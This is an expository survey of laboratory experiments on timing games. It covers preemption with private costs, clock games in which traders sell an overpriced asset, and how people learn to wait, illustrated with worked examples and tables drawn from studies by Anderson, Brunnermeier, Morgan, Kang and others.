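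Private information can also lead players to act differently when they can fight or flee. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven studied a waiting game in which each player privately knew their own strength and could fight, flee or keep waiting. A player whose opponent fled without a battle earned a bonus on top of the prize. For intermediate bonuses, the theory predicted that weaker players would flee before the others fought, so waiting would reduce the number of battles. The experiment supported the main predictions.

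This works only if the private information stays private. Oprea and colleagues drew new costs in every round, so a subject who left after 8 seconds in one round might hold out for a minute in the next, and a rival learned little from watching. If the costs had been fixed, an opponent who met the same subject repeatedly could have worked out roughly what the subject's cost was and how long it was worth waiting.

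## Seizing a prize that grows while rivals wait

El Mutún, in a remote part of Bolivia, is perhaps the largest iron ore deposit left in the world. Private investors could develop it from the 1980s, but doing so was so expensive that nobody did for two decades. Commodity prices then rose, and in late 2005 the Brazilian company EBX seized the opportunity ahead of rivals based in China and India. Anderson and colleagues use this example in the published version of *Preemption Games*.

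In their model, several investors watch a prize whose value moves randomly but rises on average. The prize may also vanish at any moment. Each investor knows only their own cost of taking it. The first to act gets the prize's current value minus that cost, and the others get nothing.

As in the war of attrition with private costs, players don't need to randomize. Each acts as soon as the prize reaches a threshold that depends on their own cost.

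### Waiting without rivals

Anderson and colleagues ran an experiment with two kinds of prize, each of which rose or fell in value by 3% five times a second. At each step, the short-lived prize had a 52.4% chance of rising and a 0.7% chance of vanishing, so it lasted about 29 seconds on average. The long-lived prize had a 51.3% chance of rising and a 0.3% chance of vanishing, so it lasted about 67 seconds on average.

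If the short-lived prize stands at 60, Ann can take it now and earn 10 points. Waiting one more step adds about 0.09 points on average, while the 0.7% chance of losing the 10 points is an expected loss of 0.07, so she should wait. The gain and the loss are equal when the prize is worth about 63.

Ann would stop there if she had to take the prize on the next step. But if the value falls, she can wait for it to recover, and if it drops below her cost of 50, she can leave the prize alone and lose nothing. This makes waiting more valuable, so her best threshold is 75, one and a half times her cost. With the long-lived prize, it is 90. Economists call the right to make an investment like this a real option, because it resembles the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

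### What rivals change

Write T for Ann's threshold, C for her cost and v for the prize's current value. Her average earnings are

(T − C) × (v/T)^β × the chance that no rival moves first.

T − C is her profit if she succeeds. The factor (v/T)^β discounts that profit for delay, and in the experiment it is the chance that the prize climbs from v to T before it vanishes. The exponent β depends on how fast the prize grows, how much it fluctuates and how likely it is to vanish. It was about 3 for the short-lived prize and 2.25 for the long-lived one. A short-lived prize that starts at 50 reaches 60 with probability (50/60)³, or about 58%. A lone investor has to balance only profit against delay.

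In the experiment's group rounds there were three investors, and each one's cost was equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 80. Suppose that Ann's two rivals both use the threshold (2C + 80)/3, where C is their own cost. If Ann's cost is 50 and the short-lived prize starts at 50, her prospects are:

| Ann's threshold | Profit | Chance the prize gets there | Chance both rivals wait longer | Average earnings | Average earnings with no rivals |
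|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 7 | 67% | 100% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 58% | 100% | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 65 | 15 | 46% | 56% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 70 | 20 | 36% | 25% | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 75 | 25 | 30% | 6% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

Ann should wait for 75 if she has no rivals, but against two rivals, doing so would earn her less than a tenth of what she gets by acting at 60.

The formula (2C + 80)/3 comes from auction theory. If the prize could never vanish, the delay term would drop out, and Ann would only weigh her profit against her chance of having the lowest threshold. A contractor faces the same problem when bidding for a job that goes to the lowest bidder, since a higher bid earns more if it wins but wins less often. Economists call this kind of bidding a first-price auction because the winner is paid their own bid. William Vickrey solved it in 1961, and his solution for three bidders with these costs is the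 formula above. It equals the average cost of the cheaper rival when both rivals' costs are above C.

For a cost of 50, the right threshold for Ann is 60. Raising it to 61 earns her one more point if no rival moves first. But her two rivals' thresholds are spread evenly between 60 and 80, so each has a 1 in 20 chance of falling in that one-point gap, and the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 10. A 1 in 10 chance of losing a 10-point profit lowers her expected profit by about one point, which cancels the gain.

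Because the prize can vanish, investors should act slightly sooner than the auction formula says. The exact equilibrium has no simple formula, but solving the equation of Anderson and colleagues numerically gives these thresholds:

| Cost | Auction formula | Three investors, short-lived prize | Three investors, long-lived prize | Alone, short-lived prize | Alone, long-lived prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
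| 50 | 60 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 75 | 90 |
| 60 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 90 | 108 |
| 70 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 105 | 126 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 144 |

The kind of prize matters a great deal to a lone investor but hardly at all to one with rivals, who has to act much sooner. With rivals, the markup falls to zero as cost rises, because an investor with a cost of 80 knows that both rivals can afford to act first.

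These thresholds don't depend on whether players can see each other's moves. In a silent duel, Ann has to worry that Ben has already fired and missed. Here, if a rival has already taken the prize, nothing Ann does matters, so she can plan as if nobody has. She also doesn't need to revise her threshold as the round goes on. If the prize reaches a new high and nobody takes it, she learns that her rivals' costs are higher than they might have been, but this raises her chances by the same factor at every threshold she could still choose.

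### The value of secrecy

Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information*, worked out the two-firm version of this game. They showed that a firm's investment threshold always lies between its own cost and the threshold of a lone investor, at a point that depends on what the firm believes about its rival's cost.

If two firms have the same cost and both know it, each wants to act just before the other, so both act as soon as the prize covers the cost and neither makes a profit, much as in the launch example. Private costs prevent this, as secret progress does in a patent race. A firm that lowers its threshold by a point gives up profit for certain and beats the rival only in the unlikely case that the rival's threshold was within that point.

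One of their examples is Wal-Mart, which in the 1960s and 1970s opened stores in towns too small for two discount retailers. They also ask why rivals who knew everything about each other wouldn't agree to share the profit if racing would destroy most of it. One possible reason is that rivals don't know each other's costs.

Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, also found that private information tends to reduce the profit lost to racing. In their model, competitive pressure rises at some times and falls at others.

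Secrecy protects profits less when there are many rivals. By the auction formula, an investor with a cost of 50 should wait until the prize reaches 65 against one rival, 60 against two, 55 against five and 51 against 29. Anderson and colleagues suspected that players in larger groups would also invest at close to cost, but they tested only groups of three. They left out pairs to get a clearer contrast, and suggested that players in pairs might try to collude, as in many laboratory markets with two firms.

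### The experiment

The 72 subjects were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with no experience of such experiments. Half played with the short-lived prize and half with the long-lived one. Each played ten rounds alone, 25 rounds in groups of three (600 groups in all) and then another ten rounds alone.

Subjects saw the prize's value on the screen as a jagged line that started at 50 in every round. A second line marked their own cost, which changed each round, and a shaded band showed that all costs lay between 50 and 80. Subjects pressed the space bar to take the prize. The computer blocked any attempt made while the prize's value was below the subject's cost, so nobody could lose money.

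In the group rounds, subjects learned whether a rival had acted only after the round ended. A table then showed all three costs, the time and value at which each player had tried to take the prize, and each player's earnings. The computer formed new groups for every round.

According to one sentence in the printed instructions, subjects would see their rivals' costs on the screen during the round. But Anderson and colleagues describe the costs as private until the round ended, and their predictions depend on that privacy.

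Subjects earned 5 cents a point when alone and 15 cents in groups, to keep their expected pay about the same. They earned $19.56 on average. Every session with the same kind of prize used the same costs, price movements and endings, which makes sessions easier to compare. The group results for each kind of prize therefore come from a single set of 25 random price paths.

### Acting sooner under competition

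Competition made subjects act much sooner. In groups, the median value at which they took the prize, or tried to, was 66 or 67 for both kinds of prize. When subjects played alone, it was about 80 for the short-lived prize and 87 for the long-lived one. These medians are product-limit estimates, which allow for censoring.

The tests behind these comparisons treat subjects or individual choices as separate observations, although each kind of prize had only three or four sessions, so they understate the uncertainty. But the differences are large. With both sets of solo rounds counted, the average value was 11 points lower in groups than in solo rounds for the short-lived prize and 18 points lower for the long-lived one.

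Every subject played alone first, so practice could have caused some of the change. The final ten solo rounds help to rule this out, because any haste caused by practice would have persisted. With the short-lived prize, subjects again waited for almost the same average value as before they had rivals (80.5, compared with 80.9).

With the long-lived prize, the same subjects' average fell from 95.9 in the first solo rounds to 79.0 in the last, still well above the group average of 69.6. In *Learning to Wait*, the researchers' separate study of lone investors, subjects instead waited longer as they gained experience. Anderson and colleagues therefore suspected that the competitive rounds had influenced the later solo ones, and left the last ten rounds out of their main analysis. Including them didn't change the main findings.

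Competition made less difference than theory predicts because subjects without rivals were too impatient. A lone investor with a cost of 65, the middle of the range, should wait until the prize is worth 97.5 if it is short-lived and 117 if it is long-lived. Lone subjects mostly invested well before that point, while the spread of values at which groups invested was close to the prediction.

The theory also correctly predicted that the kind of prize would matter only to lone investors. They waited for significantly higher values with the long-lived prize. In groups, values were instead 1 to 3 points higher with the short-lived prize at most points in the distribution, but this difference was not statistically significant.

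All these figures are from the 2008 working paper. The abstract of the version Anderson and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010 reports the same main findings: competition drastically lowers the value at which people invest, and the kind of prize makes little difference under competition.

### Who got the prize

The player with the lowest cost should always win, since a lower cost means a lower threshold. In the experiment, this player won about 80% of the time, compared with the 33% we would expect by chance. The player with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time.

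When the wrong player won, it was usually because the costs were close. The lowest and middle costs differ by 7.5 points on average, but the median difference was only 2.5 in rounds where the middle-cost player beat the lowest-cost player. The lowest and highest costs differ by 15 points on average, but the median difference was 4 when the highest-cost player beat the lowest. Little was lost in most of these rounds, because the winner's cost was only slightly above the lowest.

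### Constant markups

The theory was least accurate in predicting how markups change with cost. In equilibrium, a player with a cost of 50 adds about 8 points and a player with a cost of 70 adds about 3. Subjects added roughly the same amount, a little over 5 points on average, whatever their cost.

They may have used a simple rule, such as "act when I can make 5 points". Players with high costs may also not have tried very hard, because they had little to gain from getting the markup right. With the short-lived prize, a player in equilibrium earns an average of about 75 cents a round with a cost of 50, 17 cents with a cost of 60 and less than 2 cents with a cost of 70.

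To allow for this, Anderson and colleagues ran a second analysis that gave more weight to choices with more money at stake. Markups now fell as cost rose, by 0.14 points per extra point of cost with the short-lived prize and 0.25 with the long-lived one. In equilibrium, they would fall by a little over 0.25 on average. With the long-lived prize, the results were consistent with both the equilibrium and a constant markup of about 5 points. With the short-lived prize, they were narrowly inconsistent with both the equilibrium and a constant markup of about 6.

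The data can't settle which explanation is right. The published abstract calls support for the prediction "more qualified" than support for the others.

A subject who used a constant markup gave up very little money. Anderson and colleagues simulated a player who adds the same markup at every cost, against two rivals who play the equilibrium strategy. The best markup was about 6.5 points for the short-lived prize and 7.5 for the long-lived one. Each earned less than the equilibrium strategy, but by under one cent a round, or under 25 cents over all 25 rounds. A constant markup of 7 is close to the equilibrium markup when costs are low, which is when players earn almost all their money. It is far off only when costs are high and the player would rarely win anyway.

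This helps explain how students could earn close to what theory predicts in a game that can only be solved exactly with a computer. They only had to find a reasonable markup and stick to it.

### Markups that shrank with experience

Subjects started close to an equilibrium but didn't stick to it. Anderson and colleagues estimated how markups changed over the 25 group rounds, using the quarter of the data with the highest prize values, where almost no choices were missing. The average markup started at 7.1 points for the short-lived prize and 7.8 for the long-lived one, almost exactly the 7.15 and 7.81 of the equilibrium in which all players use constant markups. The match may be partly luck, since the estimates have standard errors of about 0.6 and 1.1 points.

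Markups then fell by about 0.11 points a round for the short-lived prize and 0.21 for the long-lived one. At a constant rate of decline, they would have reached about 4.4 and 2.7 points, respectively, by the last round.

Subjects cut their markups more than their rivals' cuts justified. Even if both rivals had cut theirs to 4.4 or 2.7, the best constant markup would still have been close to 7 for either kind of prize. Rivals' costs are spread over 30 points, so the player with the lowest cost usually wins by several points, and cutting the markup by a point rarely changes the result. By the end, then, subjects were acting too early by both benchmarks.

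Cutting markups reduced the group's earnings. With the long-lived prize, three players who all use a markup of 7.8 would each earn about 22 cents per round on average, compared with about 9 cents if all three use 2.7. One player who went back to a markup of 7 while the others stayed at 2.7 would earn about 13 cents. That gain of 4 cents a round is hard to notice when earnings depend so much on luck. Average earnings over the whole session stayed close to the equilibrium level, partly because markups began so near the right size.

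Anderson and colleagues tested whether subjects were reacting to particular kinds of disappointment, such as losing the prize to a rival. A subject with a cost of 55 who saw a rival take the prize at 65 had missed a profit of up to 10 points. Subjects cut their next markup by about 0.4 points for every point missed this way, or about 4 points in this example. They also cut it by about 0.4 points after rounds in which the prize never rose as high as their cost.

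Winners could also regret acting too early. If a subject took the prize at 62 and the next rival tried to take it at 70, the subject could have earned almost 8 points more by waiting. Subjects acted sooner after losing, and each prize taken left two losers and only one winner. Winning too early had no detectable effect on markups, even though the table at the end of the round showed winners what they had missed.

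The estimated effect of losing may be too large, because a subject who happens to wait unusually long in one round is more likely to lose it and will probably wait less in the next round anyway. But that wouldn't make markups fall steadily over a whole session. When Anderson and colleagues simulated players who reacted as the estimates suggest, markups fell somewhat faster than they had in the experiment. The estimates explained less than 5% of the variation in markup changes, though, so most of the change in a subject's markup from one round to the next had other causes.

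## Clock games: waiting after a private signal

In the preemption experiment, each player privately knew a cost, whereas in a clock game the private information is about time. Each player receives a signal that the time to act has come, but the signals arrive at different random moments, so a player who has just received one doesn't know whether the others got theirs long ago or are still waiting.

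Brunnermeier and Morgan illustrate the problem with digital music players. The Diamond Rio arrived early and led the market for a while but never won over most consumers. Apple's iPod later displaced it, and firms that followed with similar players took little of the market from Apple. A firm considering this market had to judge when the technology and the buyers were ready, and guess how many rivals had already reached the same judgement.

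The model came from finance, where Brunnermeier and Dilip Abreu had earlier used a version with very many tiny traders to study how a share can stay overpriced. Brunnermeier and Morgan reduced the players to a handful, which made it possible to run the game in a laboratory.

### How a round unfolds

Six traders each hold one unit of an asset. Its price starts at 1 and grows by 2% every period. The asset has a hidden true value, which at first grows along with the price. In each period there is a 1% chance that the true value stops growing for good. From that moment, which we can call the peak, the asset is overpriced by a growing amount.

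Each trader gets a signal that the price has passed the true value, but only after a random delay. In the main version of the game, the computer draws each trader's delay separately, with every number of periods up to 90 equally likely. These 90 periods are called the window of awareness. The first three traders to sell get the price at which they sold. The third sale ends the round, and the other three traders get the true value.

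Suppose the peak comes at period 80, when the price is 4.9. If the six signals are evenly spread over the window, they arrive at about periods 93, 106, 119, 131, 144 and 157. If every trader plans to sell 23 periods after their own signal, the first three sell at periods 116, 129 and 142, for 9.9, 12.9 and 16.6, and the others get 4.9 each. The fourth trader has known for 11 periods that the asset is overpriced and would have sold 12 periods later. The fifth and sixth never receive a signal.

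A trader whose signal arrives at period 119 can work out that the peak came between periods 29 and 119, so the true value is between 1.8 and 10.6. Everyone will have had a signal by period 209, but the trader can't tell how many others already have.

### Why everyone waits the same time

A trader who waits one more period gains 2% if the round continues. If the round ends first, the trader gets the true value and loses the difference between it and the current price. In equilibrium, traders wait until the gain equals the average loss.

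Suppose all six traders wait the same number of periods after their signals. By Brunnermeier and Morgan's formulas, when a trader's wait is over, there is about a 2.7% chance that the round will end in the next period. This chance is the same whether everyone waits 5 periods or 50, because changing the common wait doesn't change the spacing between sales. But a longer wait increases the loss from not selling in time, since the price has had more time to climb above the true value.

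| Everyone's wait after the signal | Chance the round ends next period | Share of the price lost if it ends | Average loss from waiting one more period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 periods | 2.7% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 10 periods | 2.7% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 23 periods | 2.7% | 74% | 2.0% |
| 40 periods | 2.7% | 82% | 2.2% |

If everyone sold as soon as the signal arrived, a trader who waited one more period would gain 2% and lose 1.6% on average, so each would want to wait longer. If everyone waited 40 periods, each would want to sell sooner. A shared wait of 23 periods is the only one that no trader would want to change.

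Sales in a clock game don't unravel to the start of the round because traders receive their private signals at different times, so they have no commonly known moment to reason backwards from. In the example of the two firms, launches did unravel because both firms knew that the contest would end after a year and could reason backwards from there.

Traders shouldn't sell before the signal. The true value rises with the price until the peak, so waiting until then costs nothing. A trader who sells at 5 when the true value later peaks at 8 gives up at least 3.

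In the model, the wait is the same whether the signal comes early or late. The chance of a peak is 1% in every period, so a signal at period 150 gives the same information about how long ago the peak was as one at period 250. The price is much higher at period 250, but the gain and the loss from waiting both grow in proportion to it.

This reasoning applies fully only to signals that arrive after period 90. A trader whose signal comes at period 30 knows that the peak was at most 30 periods ago, so fewer rivals are likely to have received their signals, and the true value can't be far below the price. That trader should wait longer than 23 periods. Many rounds had early peaks, so this exception is important when comparing the results with the theory.

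### Why a longer window means a longer wait

If every trader received the signal at the same moment and knew that the others had too, each would want to sell just before the others, and they would all end up selling at once. When the signals arrive over a wider window, it is harder to guess when the others will sell, so there is less to gain from trying to sell before them.

With a window of 50 periods instead of 90, the chance that the round ends in the next period is about 4.5% instead of 2.7%, because the other traders' signals are closer together. The loss if it does end is smaller, because the peak was more recent. The average loss from holding on for one more period is about 1.8% when the signal arrives and reaches 2% after 5 periods. The equilibrium wait is therefore 5 periods, compared with 23 for the longer window.

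More competition to sell at the high price also shortens the wait. If only two of the six traders could sell at the high price, the equilibrium wait with the 90-period window would fall from 23 periods to about 9. If the market were much larger but half the traders could still sell at the high price, the wait would fall only slightly, to about 20.

### The rush after a visible sale

Brunnermeier and Morgan also analysed a version of the game in which everyone sees each sale as it happens. In equilibrium, the first seller waits for a while after the signal, then sells, and everyone else sells immediately afterwards, including traders who haven't had a signal.

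Before the first sale, a trader with a signal knows that the asset is overpriced but doesn't know whether the others know. If traders sell only after their signals, everyone learns from the first sale that the asset is overpriced, and everyone knows that the others have learned it too. The five remaining traders then compete for two places, much like the firms in the launch game.

Suppose the price is 8.5 and the true value is 4.9. If all five traders sell at once, the computer picks two at random to get the price, so each earns 6.3 on average. A trader who waits while the others sell gets 4.9. The group could earn more by waiting together for ten periods, but then each trader would do better by selling one period before the rest.

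The first seller has to allow for this rush. With visible sales, a single sale by any rival sets it off, whereas with hidden sales a trader loses out only when the third rival sells. By the model's formulas, the chance that a rival sells in the next period is about 6.8%. The trader would then have a two in five chance of getting a place in the rush, and would lose about 44% of the price by missing out after waiting 14 periods. The average loss from waiting one more period is therefore 6.8% × 3/5 × 44%, or about 1.8%, which is slightly less than the 2% gain. The two become equal only after about 18 periods. Brunnermeier and Morgan predict 14 periods because their final formula in effect gives a trader caught in the rush a one in three chance of a place instead of two in five.

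In the example with a peak at period 80, a first trader who waited 14 periods would sell at period 107 for 8.3, and two of the others would sell one period later for 8.5. If sales were hidden, the second and third sellers would receive 12.9 and 16.6.

Brunnermeier and Morgan's formula implies that, with six traders and three places, visible sales shorten the first wait if the window is longer than about 60 periods and lengthen it slightly if the window is shorter. The number of traders matters far more when sales are visible. In a very large market, some trader is always about to sell, so the first seller doesn't wait.

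### Three versions in the laboratory

Brunnermeier and Morgan ran 16 sessions with 192 students. Sales were hidden in 12 sessions, six with a window of 90 periods and six with a window of 50. In the other four, the window was 90 periods and a message at the bottom of the screen announced each sale and its price. Each period lasted about half a second. Each session used one version of the game and ran for 45 rounds, except one that network problems cut to 35.

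When a student's signal arrived, the price on the screen changed from red to green, and the computer displayed the highest and lowest possible true values. After the round, students who had sold for less than the true value got a message saying so.

The experimenters presented the game as a stock-market decision because they thought students would learn it faster that way. They acknowledged that students might have behaved differently if the game had been about launching a product or had no story.

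The table compares the equilibrium predictions with the averages from the last 25 rounds, all measured in periods.

| | 90-period window, hidden sales | 50-period window, hidden sales | 90-period window, visible sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's wait after the signal: predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 |
| First seller's wait after the signal: observed | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Time from the peak to the third sale: predicted | 62 | 26 | 28 |
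| Time from the peak to the third sale: observed | 43 | 26 | 32 |
| Gap between second and third sales: predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between second and third sales: observed | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

### Which predictions held

Students waited after the signal in all three versions, and they waited longer with the longer window. This was true of the first, second and third sellers, and the differences were statistically significant even when Brunnermeier and Morgan treated each session as a single observation. The asset stayed overpriced longest with the 90-period window and hidden sales, as predicted.

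The clearest result was that subjects rushed to sell after the first sale when sales were visible. With a 90-period window, the second sale came an average of 4.2 periods (about two seconds) after the first, compared with 23.5 periods when sales were hidden. The third sale came 1.9 periods after the second, compared with 15.5 when sales were hidden.

The rush was slower than in equilibrium, where everyone sells one period after the first sale. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that students allowed for the possibility that the first seller had sold by mistake. That possibility makes the sale weaker evidence that the asset is overpriced and gives a student without a signal some reason to keep the asset.

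The first seller waited about as long whether or not sales were visible. Brunnermeier and Morgan predicted that visible sales would cut the wait from 23 periods to 14, but it averaged 7.0 periods when sales were hidden and 6.6 when they were visible. The comparison uses only ten sessions, but their averages varied so little that a fall of even five periods would probably have been detectable. Students evidently responded to a sale once they saw it, but the first sellers didn't act as if they feared setting off a rush or being caught in one.

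The size of the window also had less effect than predicted. Shortening it from 90 periods to 50 should have cut the wait by 18 periods, but it cut the first seller's observed wait by 3 and the third seller's by less than 6.

In the published article (2010), Brunnermeier and Morgan call the results "broadly consistent" with the theory's two main predictions, that waits shorten as signals come closer together and that players rush after a visible move. That is a fair description of the direction of the effects, but it would be misleading about how long people waited.

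### Why the first seller's wait looks so short

In equilibrium, all six traders wait the same time, so the first seller's wait should be as long as anyone's. But if traders differ in patience, the first seller is likely to be one of the impatient ones. Suppose one trader gets the signal at period 93 and plans to wait 35 periods, and another gets it at period 106 and plans to wait 5. The second trader sells first, at period 111, so the recorded first-seller wait is 5 periods, although the two traders' planned waits average 20.

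The second and third sellers waited longer, but censoring hides how long the most patient students would have waited. The correction described earlier puts the typical wait at about 17 periods with the longer window and 11 with the shorter one. If these estimates are right, students waited somewhat less than the equilibrium time with the longer window and about twice the equilibrium time with the shorter one.

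The precision of these estimates is unclear. The 2008 version of the paper gives 5.31 and 7.46 as their standard errors, while the 2006 version labels the same numbers as t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. The 2006 label is more plausible, because Brunnermeier and Morgan report in that version that the estimate of 11 periods was significantly different from the predicted 5, and it would not be with a standard error of 7.46. If the numbers are t-statistics, the standard errors are about 3.3 and 1.5 periods, and the estimate of 17 is less than two standard errors below the predicted 23.

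Min Jeong Kang reanalysed the data from the sessions with the 90-period window and hidden sales in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Three Experimental Studies of Reward and Decision Making* (2010). Kang calls the correction tautological because it assumes that intended waits are centred on the equilibrium wait and then estimates that wait. This criticism goes too far, because the method assumes that the typical wait is constant but doesn't fix its length, so it could produce an estimate of 11 periods where the theory predicted 5. The assumption of a constant wait is still a weakness, because the students' waits varied with when the signal arrived.

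Kang's own figures use recorded waits, without this correction. Students waited less than 23 periods on average in all six sessions, and most students' individual averages were well below 23.

The time from the peak to the third sale avoids some of these problems, because the computer recorded the end of every round. With the 90-period window and hidden sales, it averaged 43 periods instead of the predicted 62. But it doesn't measure patience directly, because the third sale comes sooner when traders' waits vary, since the first three to sell tend to be the hasty ones. With the 50-period window, the average was almost exactly as predicted, but this may be partly because some traders waited too long and others sold too early.

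### Selling before the signal

With the 90-period window and hidden sales, Kang counts 452 of the 1,507 successful sales (30%) as coming at or before the seller's signal. This count covers the whole experiment, including the early rounds, when students were still learning.

With the 90-period window, three students sold before the asset was overpriced in more than a tenth of rounds, whether sales were hidden or visible. This happened in fewer than 5% of rounds with the 50-period window. Brunnermeier and Morgan recorded the time from the peak to the third sale as zero in rounds with such early sales, which lowers the average. If these rounds made up 10% to 15% of those with the 90-period window and hidden sales, the average for the other rounds was about 48 to 51 periods, still well short of 62.

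Some of these sales were accidental, because many students kept the mouse pointer close to the selling box so that they could sell quickly. The experimenters removed only very early sales (or the whole round, when sales were visible), and an accidental sale at period 40 looks the same in the data as a deliberate one.

Brunnermeier and Morgan calculated whether mistakes could explain the rounds that ended before the peak. With visible sales, a single mistaken sale could be enough, because the other students might rush to sell in response. If each student had a 2.4% chance of selling by mistake before the peak, and the others always followed, about 14% of rounds would end too early, which matches the data for visible sales.

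With hidden sales, three students would have to independently make the mistake of selling early in the same round. At the same 2.4% rate, this would happen in about 3 rounds out of 10,000. With the 90-period window, three students sold early in more than 1 in 10 rounds, so most of those early sales were probably deliberate.

Even in the sessions with visible sales, the calculation assumes that students always followed a mistaken sale at once, but the slower rush suggests they didn't. Some of the early endings in those sessions may therefore have been deliberate too.

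### Later peaks and shorter waits

In theory, it makes no difference whether the true value peaks early or late in a round. In the experiment, students who had to wait longer for the peak were more likely to sell before their signal. In the version with the 90-period window and hidden sales, each extra period before the peak raised that chance by about 0.3 percentage points. Some increase is unsurprising, because a longer round gives students more time to make a mistake.

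Students who waited for the signal also sold sooner after it when the peak was late. With the 90-period window and hidden sales, moving the peak from period 50 to period 150 shortened the first seller's wait by about 7 periods and the third seller's by about 13. The effect was much weaker with the 50-period window.

A simple rule could produce this pattern. In a questionnaire after the session, the vast majority of students said that they waited for the price to rise by a certain amount after the signal and then sold. If that amount was a fixed number of points, students would wait less time when the price at the signal was higher. A student who wanted 2 more points would wait about 20 periods if the price was 4 when the signal arrived, but only about 9 if it was 10. In slides on the experiment, Brunnermeier and Morgan list this rule as one possible explanation, along with risk aversion,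 since students have more money to lose when the price is high.

Neither explanation accounts for all the sales made before the signal. A student could also have sold on reaching a target price, whether or not the signal had come. Or students may have thought the peak became more likely the longer it failed to arrive. Many everyday events work this way, such as an old light bulb burning out, but in this game the chance of the peak arriving was always 1% a period. A student with this misconception would worry more and more that the peak had passed and the signal was late.

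With a 50-period window, the same student would have less to fear, because without a signal the peak could have been at most 50 periods ago. This is consistent with fewer rounds ending too early in that version. Brunnermeier and Morgan proposed this explanation after seeing the data and did not test it experimentally.

Kang found that students waited less after later signals, the same pattern that Brunnermeier and Morgan had found with later peaks. Over the whole experiment with the 90-period window and hidden sales, students whose signal came 50 periods later waited about 10 periods less. Part of this pattern is consistent with good play, since students with signals in the first 90 periods had good reason to wait longer than the rest. But there is no theoretical reason for the wait to keep shrinking after period 90.

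### Matching and practice

Brunnermeier and Morgan wrote that the computer matched students at random before every round. According to Kang, it grouped them by the order in which they logged in each round, putting the first six in one market and the last six in the other. Students who were always quick to log in could have met the same opponents in all 45 rounds.

Students who logged in quickly might also have sold quickly, in which case the hasty students would have played mainly against each other. A student's best waiting time would then have depended on their group. The sessions are still independent of each other, so the comparisons between the three versions remain sound.

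Students in the clock game started out too hasty and became more patient with practice. Kang estimates that, with the 90-period window and hidden sales, recorded waits were about 3 periods longer in the last 25 rounds than in the first 20, after allowing for when the signal arrived. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, a later replication, also reports that waits moved towards the equilibrium with practice, and it attributes the short waits partly to growing anxiety. In the preemption experiment with private costs, players started close to an equilibrium and became hastier with practice.

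## Why people move too early, and when they move too late

Students in the preemption experiment took the prize too early even when they played alone, so rivals did not cause all of their haste. To study haste without rivals, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson had every student play alone for many more rounds in *Learning to Wait* (2009).

### Haste without rivals

These figures come from an earlier version of the paper, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007), *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*. In it, 69 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each played six practice rounds and then 80 paid rounds. The task was similar to the solo rounds of the preemption experiment, except that costs ranged from 50 to 110 and the prize started at the student's own cost.

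The best markup for a lone investor is a fixed percentage of the cost. It is higher when the prize is likely to last longer. It is also higher when the prize moves in larger jumps, because an investor can ignore a prize that falls and take one that rises sharply. The experimenters used four kinds of prize, with best markups of 18%, 49%, 50% and 80% of cost, and showed each student only one kind. The last two were the short-lived and long-lived prizes of the preemption experiment.

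| Best markup | Average when the student took the prize | Average allowing for censoring | First 20 rounds | Last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 13% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 49% | 24% | 32% | 26% | 37% |
| 50% | 21% | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 36% | 61% | 48% | 80% |

The second column leaves out the 56% of rounds in which the prize vanished before the student took it. The remaining columns use the product-limit estimate to allow for them.

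Students' markups were close to the best one when it was small and well below it when it was large. For each of the three larger best markups, more than 80% of the estimated markups were too low. Students waited for higher markups when the jumps were larger and when the prize was likely to last longer, but the differences were only about two thirds as big as they should have been.

Moving too early cost the students little. By the earnings formula for a lone investor, a student who always used the average markup of the first 20 rounds would have earned 89% to 93% as much as one who used the best markup, for any of the three prizes with larger markups. Real students lost somewhat more because their markups varied from round to round.

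### How far feedback corrected it

Markups rose with practice for all four prizes. With the 18% prize, students reached the predicted level about halfway through the session. With the two middle prizes, they were still well short of it at the end. Oprea and colleagues estimate final markups of 37% and 40% for those prizes, about 76% and 79% of the prediction, although they describe the final averages as within 90% of it.

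The 80% prize produced the most accurate average, almost exactly right in the last 20 rounds, but the students had spread apart. The standard deviation of their individual averages rose from 21 percentage points in the first 20 rounds to 82 in the last 20, so some must have been waiting far too long while others were still moving too early. When the experimenters treated each student as one observation, the improvement in the average was not statistically significant. The payoffs gave students little reason to converge, because earnings barely change above the best markup. A student who held out for a markup of 150% would still have earned about 90% of the maximum.

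The students seemed to learn both from acting too early and from waiting too long. The line showing the prize's value kept moving on the screen after a student had taken the prize, so those who acted early could see the profit they had missed. After missing 20 points by acting early, a student raised the next markup by about 0.9 percentage points. After losing a chance to earn 20 points by waiting too long, a student cut the next markup by about 1.5 percentage points. The difference in size between the two reactions was not statistically significant.

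Simulated investors who reacted in these proportions ended up close to the best markup for all four prizes. Investors who reacted equally to both kinds of mistake did much worse with the three larger markups. A prize sometimes rises sharply after an investor has taken it, and an investor who reacted fully to these rare regrets would wait too long. Reacting more strongly to lost prizes offsets this.

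### Clock games against patient computers

In the clock game, students sold sooner than the theory predicted, but some of this haste may have been sensible if their rivals, who were also students, were hasty too. Kang ran a version in which each student played against five computer traders that all followed the equilibrium strategy. The students knew that the computers' strategy would never change, but not what it was. The best wait after the signal was 21 periods, or just over five seconds.

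The analysis covers 63 students, 38 recruited around the University of California, Los Angeles and 25 at the California Institute of Technology. Each played 50 live rounds and 50 in which they committed to a selling time in advance, alternating between the two types in blocks of ten. In a committed round, the student learned at the start when the signal would arrive and chose a time to sell by moving a cursor along the price curve. The computer then calculated when the round would have ended.

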